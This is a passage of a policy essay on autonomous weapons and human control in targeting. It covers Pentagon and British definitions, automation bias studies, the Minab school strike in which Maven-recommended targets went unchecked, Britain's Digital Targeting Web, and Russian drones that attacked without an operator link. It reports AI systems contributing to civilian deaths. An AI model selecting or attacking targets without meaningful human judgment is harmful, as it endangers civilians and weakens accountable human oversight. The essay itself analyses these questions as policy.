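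None of this amounts to a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the pre-2023 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Like Carns, American officials describe a stricter rule than the written one. It is also hard to check how they apply the rule, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

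Enemark notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar definition in 2021. It puts more weight on what the user doesn't know. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", so the person who activated it does not choose the specific target. This definition covers Phalanx, the Harpy and a Brimstone searching a valley. The Red Cross also regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The definition does not cover the lost-link drone unless it switches targets.

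The UN expert group's 2026 definition is close to the American one, so it should classify most of these cases the same way. Mines are again hard to classify, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the group meets, already has separate rules for them. None of the five weapons would have counted as autonomous under Britain's much stricter 2017 definition.

The American definition may soon change. It has been essentially the same since 2012 (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

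CSIS wants the new version to state that software can itself be an autonomous weapon. Suppose a command program assigns each of fifty drones a different launcher to attack, and no person looks at the list. Each drone flies to the object it was given, so an official who examined only the drones could conclude that they select nothing. This is a good argument, but the current text already partly addresses it, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, and an operator has to be a person. The definition may need clarifying more than replacing. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favors an update over a complete rewrite.

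### Is choosing a class choosing a target?

An officer who sends a drone after "rocket launchers in this strip in the next forty minutes" has chosen what kind of weapon to attack, where and when. The dispute is over whether that counts as choosing a target.

The best case for saying yes is that commanders have rarely chosen individual objects. An officer who orders shelling of an enemy position doesn't know which trucks the shells will hit, and NATO's doctrine allows an area or a group to be a target. If all three launchers are lawful targets and destroying any of them would serve the purpose, it is hard to see what a human adds by choosing one. Tight limits also shrink the difference. If a field contains one launcher and nothing else, an officer who sends the drone to destroy "launchers in that field" has chosen that launcher just as much as if she had selected it on a screen.

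The reply is that the officer judged only a description, not the particular object the drone attacks. She means "enemy rocket launcher", but the software looks for a pattern in an image, and a truck carrying pipes may match it. Even when the match is correct, the software may miss facts that would have stopped her, such as an attempt by the crew to surrender. Such facts depend on the object and the moment, so she can include them in the description only if she foresees them and the sensors can detect them. Enemark makes the same point about people, arguing that software may recognize the shape of a rifle, but that doesn't establish who is carrying it or why.

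The reply is right that choosing a class of target only limits what the weapon can attack. Something else still has to select the particular object, except in cases like the field with one launcher. Whether a person must make that selection depends on whether a closer look at the object could change the decision to attack. It almost never would for a missile flying at a warship, but it sometimes would for a vehicle on an empty stretch of front. It often would for a person, because someone who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or surrendering, and a civilian may look much like a fighter on camera.

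Present British weapons therefore meet the rule Clover described, that weapons should "always require humans to choose the targets", only if choosing a class of target counts. If a human must choose each individual target, Britain gave up the rule for incoming missiles when it installed Phalanx, and its Brimstone missile can attack vehicles without meeting it. Officials who want to drop the requirement could be asking for more weapons like Brimstone, with better sensors and longer flights, or for weapons that pick out individual people.

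## When human approval is only a formality

A rule that a person must approve each strike does not ensure that the person judges the target. A sergeant who approves every target her software proposes, spending a few seconds on each, satisfies the rule, as does one who studies each target and rejects some. The first sergeant's approval is only formal, meaning that someone with the right authority presses the button before the attack. The one who studies each target exercises effective judgment, because she can refuse and probably would if the target were wrong.

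The change at issue is ending human approval of each strike, and British policy already allows the forces to do this. How much protection would be lost depends on which kind of approval they use now.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

Effective judgment has four conditions.

- **Time.** The sergeant needs long enough to look at the evidence, notice something odd and get an answer to a question about it. If she must say yes or no before the answer comes, asking is pointless.
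- **Information.** She needs the raw evidence behind the recommendation, and preferably some evidence the software never had. If her screen shows only "rocket launcher, 0.93", all she can confirm is that the software produced a number.
- **Skill.** She has to be able to read the image and to know which mistakes this software tends to make, such as taking a truck loaded with pipes for a launcher.
- **Authority.** She must be free to refuse because she is unsure, without first proving that the target is unlawful, and without damaging her career by slowing things down.

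Having more of one item on this list does not make up for lacking another. For example, an hour spent on an out-of-date file is hardly better than a minute. Boardman and McNeish's six dimensions of control cover most of the list, but the sergeant's authority depends largely on superiors, and software designers cannot supply it.

An army can't tell from the approval rate alone whether human approval is only a formality. Reviewers who approve 99% of proposed targets may be careless, or the proposals may be good. A better test is to add known non-targets to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject, much as airports test screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

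### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Much of the early research concerned pilots. For their 1999 paper *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, the students followed it about 65% of the time.

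The usual starting point for military decisions is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants answered, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This casts doubt on the idea that a short training course will fix overreliance, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

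Also in 2024, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reported two experiments closer to targeting. Participants (135 in the first experiment and 423 in the second) saw a rapid series of aerial images, said whether one of them showed an enemy, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, though they would have done better to ignore the random advice.

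These results make it hard to believe that a person's presence is a reliable check, but they don't show how often a trained officer would miss a bad target. The participants were mostly civilians with a few minutes' practice, and nobody died if they were wrong. Real responsibility might make soldiers more careful, though fatigue, fear and pressure from a commander waiting for an answer might have the opposite effect. Real targeting software is also right far more often than a coin toss, and people tend to check a reliable machine less. The experiments also don't reproduce a headquarters, where lawyers and intelligence analysts may look at the same target. Published experiments with serving personnel on real targeting software seem to be rare, and secrecy is an obvious reason.

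In one combat case, in March 2003, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. But crews under pressure can also make such mistakes without AI. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 passengers in 1988, and that investigators blamed human error.

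### A thousand targets in a day

This problem grew in scale with the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor, the attackers used the Maven Smart System to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Maven is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. It grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google helped develop the project but withdrew in 2018. The software company Palantir later took over the work. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that senior American officials told reporters the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

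The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed these targets, so the following figures are only illustrative. One reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets in a day. Twenty reviewers splitting the targets would have about 29 minutes for each one, or 14 minutes if they worked in two 12-hour shifts. If two people on those shifts had to check every target, each would have about 7 minutes per target.

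A reviewer can read a label and glance at a picture in 86 seconds. With 29 minutes, she could perhaps compare a new satellite image with an old one and look the place up on a public map, but she could not order a surveillance flight and wait for the results.

But the calculation has a serious weakness, because it uses the rate of strikes, and planners may have reviewed many fixed targets months earlier. However, The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which would leave much less time for review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to check the intelligence is "exceedingly small".

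In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, reviewers had too little time and information to reject a target for any reason other than the person's sex.

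### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, while a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In March, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, but the Associated Press later gave the state media figure as 168 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

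The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials described a chain of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted the recommendations too much.

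At least three human checks could have caught the mistake. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the computer systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. The third check was the final approval of the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, believes a person gave it, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this.

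The final reviewers may have had little chance of catching the mistake. Public information showed a school there, and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out, a reviewer who had only the outdated information, and no older image to compare with the new one, would have had little reason to doubt the target. So the 86 seconds may not have mattered much, because someone who spent the full 29 minutes rereading the same record would probably have approved the strike too.

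Accounts also disagree about what the Americans thought they were attacking. An anonymous source told reporters in March that the building had been "identified as a factory" and approved as a target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there. If so, an old label cannot be the whole explanation, because somebody must have weighed a report about the commander and failed to check it.

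#### How much of this was the software's fault?

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Semafor's sources blamed people. Palantir has since begun to stress civilian protection in its marketing, according to *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026). Claude's part is even less clear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

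Palantir may well be right in the narrow sense that Maven worked as designed. The label was wrong before Maven used it, and people were responsible for keeping the records up to date. But that is a weak defense for a system that can put an outdated record on a strike list within minutes. Its designers could, for instance, make it hold back any building whose record nobody had checked against recent imagery. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so don't get them. As the customer, the Pentagon shares the blame for that omission.

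#### What the official inquiries have found

The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not published its findings by 26 November, so the main evidence for overreliance on Maven still comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Outsiders cannot check how much weight the investigators gave to that overreliance.

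American officials have conceded a little in public. According to ProPublica, President Trump first told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran". *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that it "correlated" with an American strike, and that in June Trump said "mistakes are made".

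In September the UN mission went much further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. It found no evidence that the school had been put to military use. It concluded that the attackers had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the laws of war require, and had acted recklessly, "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026)). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission had no American evidence because the US government did not answer its requests.

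### Two opposite lessons

By every account so far, software recommended the site of the Minab school and people, not an autonomous weapon, decided to attack it, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented the attack. Some people conclude that armies need much stronger human control, and others could conclude that the approval step protects so little that Britain might as well drop it.

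The same evidence can support either dropping human approval or improving it. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes. Hurried reviewers catch 2 of them, and reviewers with enough time and fresh information would catch 16. An officer who wants speed could say that dropping approval would add only 2 mistaken strikes per 1,000 proposed targets. A critic could say that proper review would prevent 14 more than the present system does. Both are right about the arithmetic, so the choice depends on whether better review is possible and what it would require.

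Better review was clearly possible for a building like the school. A school doesn't move, public information about it existed, and an analyst had already spotted the changes. Another day's delay might have mattered if a commander was inside, but nobody has produced evidence that he was. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, better review is impossible and formal approval would only add delay. The rocket launcher under the trees falls between the two. The sergeant's approval is worth keeping if she can see an ambulance that the classifier would ignore, but it is worth much less if jamming has reduced her picture to a blur.

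A better argument for dropping approval than the low catch rate is that a weak check may do harm by making everyone else less careful. The people who maintain the database assume that the reviewer will catch their mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the database is right. If nobody approved individual strikes, engineers and commanders might take more care over testing and the limits they set in advance. Approval can also leave a junior officer blamed for errors she had no real chance of catching.

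This is plausible, but Minab gives it little support. A weapon searching on its own for Revolutionary Guard buildings would have attacked the same school if it relied on the same record. Removing the last reviewer doesn't correct the database, and it removes the one person who might still have asked why the building had a playground. There is also little sign that giving more of the work to software protects civilians by itself. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early American use of military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. That doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

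There is therefore a stronger case for improving approval where a reviewer could learn something the software doesn't know, and for relying on limits set in advance where she couldn't. Even good approval is not enough. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from a British AI security program, calls it a necessary but temporary safeguard, and argues that reviewers cannot catch problems they cannot see. Lewis thinks that whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

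Ministers who promise to keep a human in the loop could strengthen that promise by saying how long reviewers will have, what evidence they will see besides the software's output, and how often they catch errors planted to test them. Britain will need this information even if it never fields another autonomous weapon, because its planned Digital Targeting Web is also meant to speed up decisions that people will still formally make.

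## The targeting systems Britain is building

The Digital Targeting Web is meant to do for British forces roughly what Maven does for American ones. It will gather data from satellites, drones, ships and soldiers, pick out possible targets and help commanders match them to weapons. The ministry announced it in May 2025, and the government has promised a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the officials behind the project want British forces to "sense, understand, decide, effect and assess at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030.

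Carns told the Financial Times that having a human in the loop was the norm and removing the human was an exception. The team building the web seems to have said the opposite. On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, reported on ministry slides that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Whether this contradicts Carns depends on which steps of an attack the team meant.

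### From sensor to weapon

In May 2026, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) described the web as a set of linked systems, some already in use, that connect sensors, "deciders" and "effectors". Deciders work out what a sensor has found and what to do about it, and effectors, such as missiles, jammers or cyberattacks, carry out the action. Much of the data is currently held in separate systems, and staff have to move it between them.

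With the web, the hunt for a rocket launcher might go like this. A satellite picks up a suspicious radio signal near some trees. Software finds the nearest free drone and sends it to look. The drone's classifier labels a warm shape as a launcher. The software compares this with other reports, ranks the launcher against everything else it has found that hour, and proposes an artillery battery within range. An officer looks at the proposal and approves it. The battery fires, and another drone checks the damage.

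Most of these steps appear in the Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, a document for companies that might build parts of the web. The ministry wants software that automatically finds targets from every available source and presents them to users. It expects machine learning to rank the targets and AI to redirect the drones, while human operators "validate AI outputs" and make sure they comply with the rules of engagement. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July that the web would also help allocate targets to weapons, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Software would therefore do nearly all the finding and identifying and much of the selecting, but a person would still approve the attack.

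The main reason for automating so much is that staff typing coordinates from one screen into another could not keep up with the number of targets. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) considered what a British brigade would face against a Russian combined arms army, a much larger force that the head of the British Army wants a brigade to be able to defeat. One such army has 170 drone crews. Its headquarters alone might add 40 to 45 potential targets, and it would have dozens of air defense systems, each with its own radars. Ukraine's government claims that DELTA, its equivalent of the web, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

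Tollast and colleagues don't conclude that people can leave the decisions to software. The Russians would send out false radio signals to attract fire, and a real headquarters might be in a village. A phone mast might guide enemy drones and also carry calls for civilians or friendly troops. An officer who looks into such a case can strike or hold fire, but she can also send another sensor or jam the target. Software that is excellent at finding the mast may still have no good way to decide what to do about it.

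### What "human by exception" covers

Tollast and colleagues had quoted a slightly different version of the phrase in August, "automation by default, human by exception", as a strategic principle of the ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise. They took it from slides for an industry day in March 2026, two months before Carns spoke in Riga. The Bureau may have seen other slides, or one of the two may have misquoted the phrase. The slides do not seem to be public.

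JSP 936 treats "autonomous" systems as more than "automated" ones, so "autonomous by default" suggests software that makes choices, whereas "automation by default" could mean little more than having computers do the clerical work.

Neither version of the slogan specifies which step of targeting it covers. British doctrine defines targeting as the process commanders use to find possible targets, choose among them and rank them. Read literally, the slogan would therefore mean that software selects targets by default, with a person involved only in unusual cases. But the definition doesn't mention the attack itself, and the slogan could apply only to the steps before an officer receives a proposal. A person could then still approve every strike, and the slogan would be compatible with what Carns said.

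The Challenge Book supports this narrower reading, because it has operators checking the software's output and commanders authorizing action. The ministry also wrote that humans need to stay in the loop, but it described them as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which, taken literally, gives the decisions to the machine. It presumably meant that the AI should do the augmenting. But the document tells companies what to build, so a contractor could cite the sentence to defend almost any design.

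Other passages fit a wider reading. One of the guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust", and the ministry wants companies to design for "machine-speed operations" and the web to match sensors to targets automatically. Tollast and colleagues point out that a drone could then check an object that a satellite had detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involved. Gunners might still load and fire, but nobody would have judged the target. POST's examples don't settle whether a person must do so. In one, people at a headquarters confirm that enemy drones are approaching a base and order a jet to shoot them down. In the other, the system picks the best nearby weapon to use against a suspected tank, and the example ends before anyone approves the attack.

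The slides are therefore good evidence that the web's designers want to remove people from most of the work before approval, but weak evidence that the ministry has decided to end human approval of each strike. People inside the ministry may not know whether it has. Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners often lacked a shared understanding of how their roles would change, and that nobody had settled how the finished process would work. One senior policymaker told them modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades.

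If the principle did extend to approval, it would work like a bank's fraud checks, in which software passes routine payments and refers odd ones to a clerk. Suppose the web proposes 500 targets in a day, 10 of them mistakes, and the software clears 450 and refers 50 to an officer. If the mistakes look no odder than the other targets, she will see one of them on average, and the other nine will go ahead however careful she is. If the software is good at flagging doubtful cases, she might see eight. The protection would depend almost entirely on how well the software identifies exceptions.

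The school in Minab would probably not have counted as one, because its outdated label made it look like a routine military target. Some American staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, according to the Bloomberg investigation quoted by Drone Wars UK. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence for inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. This is an improvement that Britain should want in the web, but it can only find an inconsistency if the system holds newer information than the old record.

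Even on the narrower reading, the web changes the officer's job. Before, she or her colleagues might have followed the launcher for an hour before anyone suggested attacking it. With the web, she first sees the launcher as a proposed target, already ranked and matched to a weapon. She is still in the loop, but she starts out knowing less about the target, and automation bias makes it harder for her to refuse.

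### ASGARD, NYX and Taskforce RAID

ASGARD is the British Army's contribution to the web and the part closest to use. Soldiers tried a prototype at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, and POST expects the army to keep upgrading it beyond 2026. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, ASGARD includes a data system for small units on foot, a network to speed up targeting, and a one-way attack drone called the DART 250, which has three times the range of the army's current rockets. Computer Weekly reports that Oracle, BT, Faculty AI and Deloitte are among the suppliers under the purchasing framework that the ministry calls its "primary delivery route" for ASGARD.

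The ministry describes ASGARD as decision support for personnel, which implies that a person approves each attack. But after a press briefing in July 2025, insiders did not rule out letting the AI operate independently if ethical and legal considerations changed. Carns made much the same point almost a year later. In 2025 the AI was evidently not allowed to act alone, but some of those involved saw this as a rule that might change rather than a technical limit.

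Such a change could be hard to see from outside. To get a missile that searches an area unsupervised, Britain would have to buy or modify one. But in a networked system like ASGARD, the officer's approval may be one step in a software process, and an update and a new standing order might be enough to remove it. JSP 936 would require the team to examine human control again, because the system's use had changed, but the ministry is not obliged to tell the public when a team does this.

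Less is known about Project NYX, the army's plan for drones that fly with its Apache attack helicopters. The ministry does not seem to have published a rule on who would approve the drones' attacks. The helicopter's crew are the obvious candidates, since they are nearby and may still have a radio link when a headquarters has lost one. But they are also flying low in a dangerous place and operating their own weapons, so if they have to approve every strike by several drones, they may have only seconds for each. The army could instead have someone on the ground approve the strikes, with more time but a less reliable link.

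Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development) is a ministry team with £100 million to speed up the adoption of AI. Its work includes AI for swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with each other. Human approval of a swarm's attack can take different forms. If an officer approves attacks on six launchers and software decides which drone attacks which launcher, a person has still selected every target. But if the officer approves an attack on "the launchers in that wood", the software selects the targets, and the swarm may find more launchers than the officer expected. The ministry has apparently not explained which of these it would count as sufficient human involvement.

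Drone Wars UK reports that ministers have also given the taskforce "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Ministers cannot waive the legal review of new weapons, because it is a treaty obligation. However, the exemptions could extend to JSP 936, which is the ministry's own procedure. RAID could then build a swarm without the record of human involvement that other teams must keep. The ministry could clarify this by listing the controls that still apply.

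Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists 26 military AI programs and notes that the ministry refused to give any details of three belonging to the RAF, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Secrecy about how a weapon works is often reasonable, but it is harder to justify hiding whether a person has to approve its attacks, since disclosing that would not tell an enemy much.

### The Defence Investment Plan

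The Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026 provides £1.8 billion for the web, compared with the £1 billion the government announced in 2025. The plan also includes £5 billion for drones and more than £5 billion for AI, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. A new Uncrewed Systems Centre, in a 545,000-square-foot building in Swindon, will develop and test drones and support the web.

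This is a lot of money for software that speeds up attacks, but spending it doesn't decide who approves them. MiGFlug's claim that the plan commits Britain to some weapons that need no authorization for each strike looks doubtful. The chapters on targeting and AI, where such a commitment would most likely appear, don't include one.

The timetable may slip. The web relies on the Digital Backbone, a separate program of shared networks and cloud computing, and POST notes that its delivery plans are running late. RUSI also complained in an earlier commentary, *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, of "a dearth of outcome metrics", meaning that the ministry had few ways to tell whether the web was working.

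The slides contain a metric of sorts, a goal of "XX targets in XX time", which Tollast and colleagues quote with the numbers missing. Tollast and colleagues also mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. A goal like this rewards a team for proposing more targets rather than the right ones, so an officer who rejects a doubtful launcher lowers her unit's score. Tollast and colleagues warn that such goals can push human judgment aside, and note that neither the campaign in Iran nor the one in Gaza had yet produced a strategic victory despite the enormous number of strikes.

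### Data from Ukraine and links with allies

A 2026 agreement with Ukraine gives Britain access to battlefield data, which may be worth more to a targeting program than another few hundred million pounds. Ukraine can supply training pictures of real Russian launchers under netting, in snow and half hidden by smoke. Training on these pictures should make the drone in the example mistake fewer trucks for launchers.

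The data will help least in populated areas, where mistakes are likely to matter most. Much of the front in eastern Ukraine is open country that most civilians have fled, so a network that performs well there may do worse in an Estonian town where people are still driving to work. Better recognition also strengthens the case for ending human approval of each strike, since a reviewer adds less when the software is usually right. But British officials should then test the software where they expect to use it.

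Britain also made an agreement with the United States in 2026. More generally, the Challenge Book says the ministry wants to pass British targeting data "direct to allied effector based on prioritisation", so British software might find a launcher that another country's missile then destroys. British policy would govern only part of such an attack. An American battery would follow American rules on human judgment, and a British officer might never learn whether anyone had looked at the target before the battery fired. A British gun could also fire at a target that an ally's software had selected.

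Tollast and colleagues also warn that one country's system may mark a strike on a building as too risky for civilians while an ally's unconnected system lists the same building as a legitimate target. They want allies to align their targeting policies now, before a war. To align their rules on human approval, allies would have to agree which country's officer gives it and what information that officer must be able to see.

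### Can safeguards speed things up?

Another principle in the March slides has drawn more criticism than "human by exception". The web's core team wrote that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues responded that this "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". They argue that legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps, and that even automated ones cannot speed up targeting. The campaign group Article 36 has also criticized the principle.

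The comparison with friction is a little unfair if the team meant that checks should be faster. Software can compare a target with a list of protected sites in under a second, while a person might need several minutes to find the right list. Lawyers can settle a difficult category of target before a battle, which avoids an argument during it. A commander may also hesitate less to use a system that he or she knows engineers have tested thoroughly. In February, officials described this aim more carefully to Tollast and colleagues, as increasing the speed and capacity of targeting "while maintaining quality".

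But some safeguards work only by causing delay. If the drone has a poor view of the farmhouse beside the launcher, the right check may be to wait ten minutes for a second drone to look from the other side. The launcher might drive away in that time, and the officer has to accept that risk. An official who took the slide's "must" literally would treat the wait as a design fault and try to remove it. This would be a bad time to teach engineers that a check has failed if it slows things down, because the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with an "expert" group and, according to Tollast and colleagues, recently pointed to weaknesses in its own policies for reducing civilian harm.

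Speed will also change who approves strikes. British ministers and senior officers got used to overseeing individual strikes during the campaigns against terrorist groups, when staff could plan an operation for weeks. Tollast and colleagues think this cannot continue in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, and that mid-level or even junior commanders will have to decide on most of them. UK Defence Journal called this the paper's most direct implication for Whitehall. A human would still be in the loop, and a captain near the front may know more about the target than a minister does. But she will have less time, fewer lawyers to consult, and a system designed to treat her involvement as the exception.

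Ministers could partly make up for this by setting more precise limits in advance, as Tollast and colleagues suggest. Some of the practitioners they interviewed, however, doubted that Britain needed such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, since its enemies do not feel bound by them.

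## The argument that adversaries will not wait for humans

Carns reasoned in much the same way in Riga when he said that Britain's adversaries "won't care" about keeping a human in the loop. His remark leaves out most of the steps, but they are easy to fill in:

1. Adversaries will use weapons that choose their targets alone.
2. Such weapons give a large military advantage.
3. Weapons under closer human control cannot match it.
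4. Britain has to build and authorize the ability before a war starts.
5. So Britain should be able to remove the human.

"Removing the human" here means letting a weapon select and attack a particular target within limits that people set before launch, with no person approving the attack or able to stop it. The 2022 standard already allows this in principle, so the argument is mainly about what Britain should build and when it should use it. Removing the limits too would need a much stronger argument, and the officials who want human involvement to be "optional" have not published one.

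### Who already uses such weapons

In February 2026 Carns told reporters that the war in Ukraine held "huge lessons for us within the UK", according to Kohanets in *Ukraine War Is Rewriting Warfare With AI, Drones, and Robots*. Nearly all the public evidence of autonomous weapons in combat comes from that war, and its quality varies widely. It is hard to show that a drone attacked without a person, though fairly easy to show that it could have done so.

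The Financial Times reports that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone made by the Lviv company Twist Robotics, uses computer vision to find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. This is decent evidence of what the drone can do, but it doesn't establish that any particular strike went ahead without an operator's approval. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, may attack Ukrainian targets autonomously, but the newspaper called the level of human involvement "unclear". The evidence that either weapon has been used in combat without human involvement is weak.

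Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has made a more specific claim. According to his account in Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Once in "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. Another Small Wars Journal item adds that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died.

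The story became public only on 10 June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but he also wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. The absence of humans is therefore plausible but unproven. If he is right, the test would probably not have met the British standard, because "everything" sets no limit on the type of target.

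The best-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian newsroom in exile, lists the evidence that Ukrainian experts, officials and forensic investigators gave the newspaper:

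- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones, of a type that costs a few hundred dollars.
- One computer was unencrypted, so experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They also examined code that showed which kinds of target it could recognize and attack.

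A drone without an antenna cannot receive an order to stop, so the lack of one is good evidence that no human was in or on the loop. But that evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article.

How much the software chose is less certain. The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where the software picks an object such as a propane tank. If so, a person chose the gas station and the software chose the tank, but neither chose the three people. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target. Moffett (2026) also writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the civilians were not the target, though he thinks that treating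 every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. The strike therefore shows that Russia has started to remove people from the final targeting decision, but not that its software chooses people as targets.

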